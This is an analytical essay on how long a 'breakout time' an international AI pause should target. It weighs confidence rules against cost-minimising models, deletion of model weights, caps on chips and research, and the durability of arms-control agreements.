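Some operations researchers have criticized chance constraints. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a *Management Science* article, compares them with stochastic programming with recourse, a method that assigns a penalty to the corrective action needed when a plan fails, and concludes that chance constraints are "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

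Part of this criticism is that the rule doesn't account for how far the true breakout time falls below the floor. Under the rule, a violator who finishes a day before the response takes effect counts the same as one who finishes eight months before, although in the second case governments might not even have detected the project. Two limits can both give 95% confidence but differ in how bad their failures are. With an error factor of three and a three-year target, the true time is under 7.6 months in the worst 1% of cases. With an error factor of five and a five-year target, it is under 6.2 months.

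A longer target also requires stricter limits on AI, and the formula m = R·exp(zσ) leaves out what the parties lose under those limits. A ten-year target meets the condition as well as a three-year one does. The formula gives the shortest target for a chosen confidence level, but the choice of level depends on harms and losses that it omits. With an error factor of three, raising confidence from 95% to 99% cuts the risk of falling below the minimum from 5% to 1% but adds almost 21 months to the target. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the parties need to know how much harm a breakout would do and how much they would lose under the stricter limit.

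## What a multi-year target requires of models, chips and research

The designers of a pause can lengthen breakout time by lowering the permitted frontier, deleting the models above it, limiting how many chips anyone holds and restricting research into better algorithms. A target of two or three years would probably require more than one of these measures, because the frontier is already close to recursive self-improvement.

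### How far back a three-year target reaches

The September 2026 proposal estimated that full recursive self-improvement was one to two years away. If so, a freeze would fall one to two years short of a three-year target, assuming a violator worked as fast as the whole industry. In the simplest calculation, the parties would make up the difference by returning to the AI capabilities of one to two years earlier. That means September 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, or September 2024, when GPT-4o was still among OpenAI's best models.

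Rolling AI development back a year would add less than a year to the breakout time, because a violator would know which methods had worked. If it repeated the lost work at four times the original speed, each year rolled back would add only three months. But most violators would have far fewer chips than the industry, so even a freeze with no rollback would leave them with more than one or two years of work.

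The table shows how small a violator's share of the industry's research chips would have to be for a freeze alone to give a breakout time of three years. As in the earlier check of Plan A's estimate, research speed rises with computing power raised to an unknown exponent.

| Time the industry would need | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| 1½ years | 10% | 25% | 37% |
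| 2 years | 26% | 44% | 56% |

A covert project with 1% of the chips would need about four years even in the worst of these cases, but a state that quit the agreement openly might have a quarter of the chips or more. The top row may also be the most realistic, given Jurkovic's forecast for 2027.

### Deleting the stronger models

A lower limit does little to lengthen breakout time if the forbidden models still exist. If a company kept the weights (the trained parameters) of a forbidden model, the company or someone who stole them could violate the pause and would start from that model. The parties have to delete the weights to move the starting point back.

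The September proposal would delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Its author calls this a gut instinct and worries about how much such models speed up research. The author doesn't think GPT-6 could improve itself without people, and thinks a pause that kept it would be possible but riskier.

Deletion is feasible because the public uses these models through the companies' servers and has no copy of the weights. It would also end distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, except for developers who had already saved a large set of outputs. The proposal describes Chinese companies as heavily dependent on distillation.

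Governments have agreed before to destroy weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships each navy had to scrap, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Inspectors could watch a shipyard break up a battleship, but if they watch a company erase a model file, they can't be sure it was the only copy.

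### The limit set by open-weight models

Deleting models can't leave a violator with less than the best open-weight model. Hosting sites can take such a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and a government planning a breakout would have kept one.

Deletion can therefore gain at most the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. The September proposal put that gap at six to eight months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score equalled that of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released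 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Tests of narrower skills show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on computer security.

| Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Measured by |
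|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | general | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | computer security | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | general | 3 months | Raschka |

None of these tests measures how much a model speeds up AI research, which matters most for breakout time. If open models lag in that ability by as little as they do on Raschka's index, deleting Fable 5.1 would gain nothing, because a violator could download an equally capable model. If they lag by six or seven months, deletion could still push a violator back to roughly the level of Fable 5.0, which came out in June 2026. Either way, deletion removes at most a few months of progress, while the simple calculation requires removing one to two years.

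The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the same gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In a pause, the gap also limits how long the parties have to delete models. They gain most by deleting a model soon after its release, and once an equally good open model is out, they have only the other means left.

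### Trading models against chips

In the proposal's example, pausing at GPT-6 with N chips gives roughly the same breakout time as pausing at Fable 5.0 with 2N chips, because the extra chips make up for the weaker starting model.

The example implies a particular value for the step between the two models. Let T be the breakout time from GPT-6 with N chips, and d the time a violator with N chips would need to get from Fable 5.0 to GPT-6. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, the two pauses are equal when the second allows M chips, where

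M/N = ((T + d)/T)².

For T = 3 years and M = 2N, d is about fifteen months, which seems too long. Fable 5.0 came out in June 2026 and GPT-6 already existed in September, so no more than about three months of industry progress separated them. A violator working at half the industry's speed would need about six months to make the same progress, and the weaker model would then justify only 1.4N chips. Negotiators who used the example's exchange rate would therefore allow too many chips.

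The example is now harder to apply because Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5.0 on that index. By that measure, a limit at Fable 5.0 would no longer hold a violator back, and the parties would get nothing in return for the second N chips.

Another advantage of a lower frontier is that the parties may only need to control how models are trained. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can substantially automate AI development, the parties also have to control how people run it. Inspectors would find that harder than controlling training, because running a model for research looks much like running it for customers. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because the models that existed in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to need controls on their use. METR has since tentatively found that AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so it would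 not be safe to assume that a pause at the late-2026 frontier could do without those controls.

### Caps on training and on chips

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, provides for monitoring of those above 10^22, and separately limits further training of existing models to 10^23. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the open ones, but think the parties can prevent large modifications.

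The cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites follows from these limits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers at half its theoretical speed. The table compares the largest permitted cluster with a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

| Operations | Time on 16 H100-equivalents | Time on 10,000 |
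|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (monitoring begins) | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 (limit for existing models) | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10^24 (limit for new models) | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | about 130 years | 11 weeks |

The cap makes it impractical to train a forbidden new model on unmonitored chips. It protects less well against someone improving an existing model, since sixteen chips can reach the limit for such improvements in ten weeks. It also works only if inspectors find larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and one such site could repeat GPT-5's training in under three months.

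Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the main limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, to leave a buffer for better algorithms. That buffer has probably shrunk. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the low end of the published range, then a training run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 4 × 10^24 did in August 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which the limit was meant to exclude, was trained at the scale of the larger run.

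How much slower AI would improve with less computing power is uncertain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which an AI's time horizon depends on training computation and algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the computing power spent on experiments. The higher β is, the more quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons.

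Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. They tested one of the model's predictions on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both, but they don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

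A pause would hold the number of chips roughly constant, which is stricter than the slowdown they studied. With E fixed, the same equation gives the time for a k-fold gain from algorithms as (k^β − 1)/(βg), where g is the growth rate at the start. They estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, so g = ln 3.5. A tenfold gain would take 1.8 years if progress continued at that rate, 2.6 years if β is 0.3 and 7.2 years if β is 1. Depending on β, a freeze on chips could therefore delay a tenfold gain by less than a year or by more than five, though these values of β are only illustrations.

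The model also treats computing power as the only input to research. This rules out the danger that a pause is meant to prevent, in which AI systems doing research keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips. The forecast is therefore better evidence about the early part of a breakout than about the end.

### Restricting research on algorithms

If the parties limited only chips, better algorithms would gradually undo the limit. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

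Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, equivalent to two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far less still. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would limit monitored training runs to methods on an approved list.

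A cap on chips would not have the same effect, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was, then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

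Even a strict limit of eight H100 chips would have blocked only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and could be checked without training a model. The experiments for the transformer ran on a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

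Several features of the study could change the result:

- Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale, so a cap might have blocked more than half.
- Researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully, so it might have blocked less.
- Barnett counted every innovation equally. MIT FutureTech's finding that most gains came from methods that help more at larger scale suggests that a small project would get less out of the half it could still develop.
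- The study excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories.

The number of operations these experiments use has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding experiments that need almost none. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100 chips, and a cap near that level might then slow research. For now, the study is good evidence that the parties would have to restrict research directly.

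Such a ban might work because few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Parshall assumed that algorithmic progress would be 1.5-fold a year under a strict pause. If a ban slowed a violator's progress from threefold a year to that rate, a thirtyfold gain would take more than eight years instead of about three. But no study has measured how a ban would affect a state that hires its own researchers and keeps their results secret.

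### Measures that buy months and measures that buy years

Some current proposals would slow the industry without lengthening breakout time much. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of accelerating progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Deleting a single generation of models would add little breakout time for a similar reason.

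A larger measure is a cap on the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company devotes 64% of its computing power to this work, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. They are not very confident in the details and think a year would probably not be enough.

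A waiting period and a restriction on using chips for research would both delay the date at which law-abiding companies reach dangerous AI. Neither would slow a violator much, because it could ignore the waiting period and return its chips to research as soon as it broke the agreement. To lengthen breakout time, the parties have to take away something a violator can't quickly get back.

| Measure | Possible effect on breakout time | Basis |
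|---|---|---|
| Delete all models above the best open-weight one | adds months | measured lags on tests, none of them of AI research |
| Leave a departing state a tenth of the industry's research chips | about 3 to 6 years, where the industry would need 1 to 2 | assumed square-root rule |
| Halt most algorithmic research | thirtyfold gain takes 8 years instead of 3 | assumed rates of progress |

Deleting AI models adds the least breakout time, and only its effect has been estimated from measurements. The evidence that limits on chips and research can add years comes from modeling, and limits on chips would add much less time if AI researchers could make progress with few experiments.

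The MIRI draft lets existing chips keep running, which is also hard to reconcile with a multi-year target. The draft allows its governing council to limit chip production so that no member builds up a stock and then leaves, but this limit doesn't affect the data centres a state already has. A three-year target would probably require the parties to destroy many of a state's chips, or to place them where the state could not seize them if it quit.

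## Weighing too short a margin against too long a one

Choosing a confidence level such as 95% implies a judgement about how the harm of a breakout compares with the burden of stricter limits. Economists and statisticians have studied similar choices since the 1950s, mainly how much stock to hold and how high to build dikes, and their methods apply to a pause with few changes.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

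Standard forecasting methods treat errors in either direction as equally bad. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, pointed out that the two directions often have different costs in economics and management, and suggested adding a constant to the forecast to allow for this. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error and equal in both directions, the best forecast is the median, as *Price Prediction under Asymmetric Loss* explains. If guessing a unit too low is 19 times as bad as guessing a unit too high, the best forecast is the 95th percentile, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. According to *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, the size of the correction should also depend on features of the forecast's uncertainty, such as how widely the errors spread.

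A shop has the same problem when it orders stock before it knows the demand. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, solved an early version by putting a "depletion penalty" on running out. In their simplest case, the penalty is the same however large the shortage. The best stock S is then the level at which one more unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties:

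f(S) = unit cost / penalty,

where f is the probability density of demand. Two stock levels can satisfy this equation, and the best one is on the falling side of the density curve.

Earlier writers set an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues replied that anyone who picks such a probability is implicitly judging how much damage running out would do. They preferred to state the damage openly, though they conceded that organisations outside commerce can estimate it only roughly.

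Dutch engineers faced a much more serious version after February 1953, when a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. They asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high to build the dikes. In the simplest model of van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the building cost rises in proportion to the height, while the yearly chance of a flood falls exponentially. The extra height that minimises the total cost is

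X = (1/α)·ln(100·p₀·V·α / (δ·k)).

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a flood at the present height, V the value of everything behind the dike, k the building cost per metre, δ the interest rate in per cent, and α the rate at which the chance of a flood falls with height. Because V is inside the logarithm, doubling the possible loss always adds the same height, about 25 centimetres by one of the paper's estimates.

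Many of these constants were poorly known. Using the most pessimistic value for each gave a height of 6.73 metres, but van Dantzig thought that combination too pessimistic and considered about 6 metres safe enough. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, later called the solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. The simple version still shows how to get a definite height from a limited budget and a possible disaster.

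### The best target for a pause

Let m be the target breakout time and R the floor. Each extra year of target costs the parties c, because they have to delete better models, give up more chips or stop more research. L is the loss from a breakout that outruns the response, multiplied by the chance that someone tries. The parties then choose m to minimise

c·m + L·Φ((ln R − ln m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the spread of the errors in logarithms, as in the confidence rule. A longer target raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best target, a little more strictness costs exactly as much as it saves:

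φ(z)/(σm) = c/L, with z = ln(m/R)/σ,

where φ is the normal density. This is the stock-level condition of Arrow and colleagues, with the target in place of the stock. Taking logarithms gives a quadratic equation in z, and its larger root gives the best target:

z = −σ + √(σ² + 2·ln[L/(c·R·σ·√(2π))]), and **m = R·exp(σz)**.

With a one-year floor and an error factor of three, an L/c ratio of 19.4 gives a target of three years, the same as the 95% rule. The table shows the cost of other targets at that ratio, in multiples of the cost of one year of target.

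| Target | Cost of strictness | Expected loss from a breakout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 years | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 years | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Setting the target two years too short adds 6.7 to the total, while setting it two years too long adds 1.2. A one-year error adds 0.9 if the target is too short and 0.4 if it is too long. Designers who are unsure of the best target should therefore lean toward a longer one.

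*AI breakout time* doesn't give a ratio, and it dismisses the cost of destroying models with "so be it". But preferring one target to others implies a ratio. With an error factor of three, anyone who prefers a target of three years to both two and four must put L/c between about 10 and 32. If they also think there is a one-in-five chance that someone will try to break out, the harm from a breakout that outruns the response must be 50 to 160 times the cost of adding a year to the target.

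The model treats the chance of an attempt as fixed, although a longer breakout time may discourage violators. Like the confidence rule, it doesn't account for how far the true breakout time falls below the floor.

### Whether the argument would justify any margin

The best target rises with the possible loss, but slowly. This asymmetry therefore doesn't necessarily justify a target of ten or fifty years, even if a breakout might be catastrophic.

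| L/c | Best target | Chance that the true time is below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 years | 41% |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 9% |
| 19 | 3.0 years | 5% |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 1% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 years | 0.1% |

Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 nearly doubles the target. A ten-year target would need a ratio of about 6,400, so anyone who proposes that target has to claim that the loss is enormous or that strictness does almost no harm. The targets in the last two rows also depend on the far end of the error distribution, where the evidence is weakest.

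The objection does succeed against someone who treats the loss as infinite, because no finite target would then be long enough, and any measure that reduced the risk at all would be justified, whatever its drawbacks. This is a reason to give the loss a finite value, however large.

If the ratio is below about 2, any target does more harm than good, so the parties do best with no limit. Just above that ratio, the best target is already about 14 months. So with an error factor of three, any case strong enough to justify a limit also justifies some margin above the floor.

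### What very wide error bars do

Wider error bars justify a longer target, but only up to a point. In the next table, the floor stays at one year and L/c at 19.4, and only the uncertainty changes.

| σ | Error factor | Best target | Chance of falling below the floor | Total cost, in years of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 years | 1% | 2.2 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 3.0 years | 5% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 years | 10% | 5.5 |
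| 1.5 | 12 | 3.6 years | 20% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 27 | 3.3 years | 28% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 139 | 2.5 years | 38% | 9.9 |

As the error factor grows, the best target rises to about 3.6 years and then falls. Under the 95% rule, the target in years equals the error factor, so it would keep rising, to 12 years and eventually to 139.

The best target falls because extra margin adds less and less safety. At this ratio, adding a year to the target is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of falling below the floor by at least 5.2 percentage points. When σ is 0.67, going from two years to three lowers that chance from 15% to 5%. When σ is 3, the same step lowers it only from 41% to 36%, which barely meets that threshold. If designers have almost no idea how long a breakout would take, adding a year to their estimate changes little about the true time.

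A shorter target doesn't help here, since it leaves a 38% chance of failure and has the highest total cost in the table. Error factors above ten are also extreme. The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was off by a factor of just over four. As the error factor rises from 2 to 12, a more plausible range, the best target still lengthens, but only from 2.4 years to 3.6. The point at which the best target starts to shorten also depends on the stakes. If L/c is 100, the best target rises to about ten years and starts to fall only when the error factor reaches about 50.

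The two rules agree at an error factor of three but diverge soon above it. At a factor of 12, the cost model's target leaves a one-in-five chance of falling below the floor. Anyone who finds that risk intolerable believes, in effect, that L/c is higher than 19.4, and should put the higher figure into the model. The confidence rule does not make this judgment explicit, and when estimates are poor it can require a target longer than anyone would accept.

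Poor estimates are a strong reason to invest in better ones. Cutting the error factor from three to two lowers the total loss from 4.0 to 2.8, a reduction equivalent to more than a year of target breakout time. The best target falls to about 2.4 years, whereas the 95% rule would lower it to two. At 2.4 years, the gain is split between a looser limit and more safety, with the chance of falling below the floor dropping from 5% to 2%.

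### Costs of pausing and costs of a longer target

Van Dantzig's calculation includes an initial cost, which the government pays if it decides to raise the dikes at all. That cost is the same at every height, so it doesn't appear in the formula for the best height and affects only the decision whether to build.

Many serious objections to a strict pause apply to a one-year target almost as much as to a three-year one. For example, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways a pause could backfire. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism, work might move to secret projects or less cooperative states, and a temporary halt might become permanent.

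The paper's main argument is about delay. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

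That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better than either. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

t = (1/r)·ln[P(h₀ + r)/(h₀ − h₁)],

where P is the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and h₀ and h₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives these delays.

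| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 30% | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and falls at an intermediate pace. If safety research achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths for no benefit, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough. The best launch date also differs between people, because those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain.

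The target breakout time describes how far below dangerous AI the parties hold the frontier during a pause, while the delay is how long the pause lasts. A six-month pause could therefore have a three-year target. A longer target postpones superintelligence only by the time developers need after the pause to recover the progress they gave up.

Bostrom's assumptions give a rough value for L/c. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 dies during each year of delay and misses the longer life, whereas extinction would take it from everyone. If each year of target postponed superintelligence by a full year, L/c would be 40 times the combined chance that someone attempts a breakout and that the breakout would kill everyone if it outran the response. At a combined chance of 50%, L/c is 20 and the best target is three years. At 10%, L/c is 4 and the best target is about 1.7 years.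 Below about 5%, no limit is worth the delay.

Each year added to the target would probably cause less than a year of delay, because developers can repeat old work faster than they first did it. If they repeated it four times as fast, a combined chance of 10% would give a ratio of 16 and a target of 2.8 years. So a person could accept Bostrom's values and still want a multi-year target. The dispute would then be mostly about how likely a breakout is and how deadly it would be. Including future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out of this paper, would raise the ratio much further.

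People would also miss out on some AI services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates this loss for a company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the normal path of development while keeping any spare chips on safety research. Its customers lose all the value of its services in the first two years, and 13% over the full five years. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. It also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which lets the company catch up using a smaller share of its chips. Customers could lose more under a cap on chips.

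### Safety research on weaker models

A longer target breakout time means the best permitted AI system must be weaker. In the acceleration model, which uses invented figures, lengthening the target from one year to three lowers the frontier from 55% to 19% of the way to dangerous AI. Safety researchers would then spend the pause studying systems that differ more from the ones they worry about.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once human-level AI exists, because researchers could then test the real system, rather than guess about it, and use its abilities in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower. In many of the modelled scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

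One of the six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A makes a similar argument about slowdowns in general. Making AI pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment) might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, so help from capable AI could matter more than extra time. Research on weak models may also transfer poorly. If the world had slowed down before the invention of the transformer, researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned. On this view, five years spent well could reduce the risk far more than ten years at a low level of capability.

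The 2025 MIRI draft, which came out before either version of this reasoning, contains an answer to it. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve the alignment problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would increase the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The plan also works only if the early systems are aligned or if people can get useful work out of unaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think that neither condition is likely and that either would be hard to confirm.

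Another weakness of a late pause is its short breakout time. Once a system at the edge of danger exists, a violator who holds or steals a copy has very little left to do. The pause Bostrom prefers would therefore have a breakout time close to zero, and would be safe only if everyone with access to the system could be relied on not to use it. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing.

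In Gan's scenario, a company starts extra safety work on its weakest models and continues as they improve. The early work still helps at the end because Gan assumes that whatever researchers learn keeps protecting every later system. If that knowledge loses value as AI advances, safety research has to be more productive to keep both the risk and the delay within fixed limits. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

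If weak models make poor test subjects, the parties could keep a somewhat better model and cut chips further to preserve the same breakout time. Those cuts would hamper safety researchers, who need chips for experiments. The parties could also keep a stronger model for a few supervised safety teams, but a thief or a defecting government could start from that model, so the parties would have to measure breakout time from it.

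### A deal that is harder to sign and keep

The same Plan A author gives rough probabilities of a "great future" under three policies.

| Policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of crude slowdown, with harsh limits on computing power and no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are the judgements of one person, who advocates the policy in the first row. The author concludes that the quality of a slowdown matters more than whether there is one, since the first two rows differ by 45 points and the last two by 30. The author also warns that a slowdown that is too early or badly run can do net harm. It may use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals, and leave the world with more chips for a later race. Bostrom similarly fears that people will see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later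 one they need.

This warning matters for the length of the target, because a longer target means stopping at an earlier stage. But the table is a weak argument against strictness, because by the author's numbers even a crude slowdown with harsh limits makes a good outcome two and a half times as likely as it would be with no slowdown. The author still doesn't consider such a slowdown reliably beneficial.

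The first author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20%, but regards breakdown of the deal as the bigger and more neglected danger. Another member of the Plan A team estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown collapses or seriously degrades within ten years, equivalent to about 6.7% a year. The risk of breakdown is one reason to prefer Plan A to a complete halt, which would have to last longer.

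The history of arms control gives mixed support for the estimate that an AI deal would have a 50% chance of surviving ten years. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a decline in arms control since 2002, when the United States decided to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States suspended its part in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2018, and Russia suspended New START in 2023, three years before it expired in February 2026. Yet the first two treaties, which dated from 1972 and 1987, each lasted about thirty years. The United States left the Iran deal after less than three years. The 50% estimate is plausible, but there are precedents for a deal lasting much longer than ten years.

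A longer target has two opposite effects on this risk. Its stricter limits give each party more to gain by leaving, but its lower frontier leaves everyone further from dangerous AI if the deal collapses. Growth in the stock of chips can cancel that benefit. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, estimates that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have without the chip build-up if Plan A failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040.

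A simple calculation shows how much political risk is worth accepting for an extra year of target breakout time. Suppose there is an even chance that someone tries to break out under a lasting deal, and that having no deal is as bad as a breakout that outruns the response. With a one-year floor and an error factor of three, a longer target then reduces overall risk only if it lowers the chance of a lasting deal by less than the following proportions.

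| Change in the target | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of a lasting deal |
|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 years | 19% |
| from 2 to 3 years | 5% |
| from 3 to 4 years | 1.6% |

These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 47.5% counts as 5%. If having no deal were only half as bad, the acceptable falls would roughly double. In either case, the second year is worth negotiating hard for, the third is worthwhile only if it loses little support, and a fourth could easily do more harm than good. This is a stronger argument against a very long target than the loss of AI services, because it holds even for someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe.

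Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their much stricter agreement, and that it would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would accept these harms, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risks governments tolerate elsewhere. They also think that waiting makes a deal harder, because chips spread and states may build secret facilities. They think a five-year pause might be too short, so they would plan for a long one and let leaders end it early if the problems turned out to be easier than expected.

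They propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The parties to a pause could raise the target breakout time in stages too, signing at two years and moving to three once inspections had built some trust. This would work better for chips than for models. The parties can remove more chips later, but each strong open-weight model released in the meantime would permanently limit how far back they could move a violator's starting point.

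## Why breakout time shrinks during a pause, and what that does to deterrence

A target breakout time applies to the day a pause begins. If factories keep making AI chips after that, a violator who waits can do the same forbidden research with more computing power, so breakout time falls even if nobody has trained a better model.

The economist Li Gan studies this decline in *Agreements Have a Clock* by modeling a pause between two rival countries. Gan works out when each country would rather comply than cheat, and finds that a pause that deters cheating at first may later fail to.

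### How long a country has to respond

In the main example, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research.

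In the simplest version, own research adds a constant amount a each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, and the gap is G at the start. The follower then draws level after

T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In the full model, research can accelerate. Gan sets the model's constants so that the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

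The response window, w, is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development after discovering the violation. It differs from a breakout time because it depends on when the violator overtakes the paused leader, not on when anyone reaches dangerous AI. But like a breakout time, it sets a deadline for discovering the violation.

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, both before and during the pause. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. The gap between the two countries stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would therefore find one in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

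### Why a longer window makes deterrence cheaper

Gan treats the decision to comply as a game. Each government either pauses or secretly advances, and its payoff depends on what the other does.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff in the example |
|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond (T) | 3.2 |
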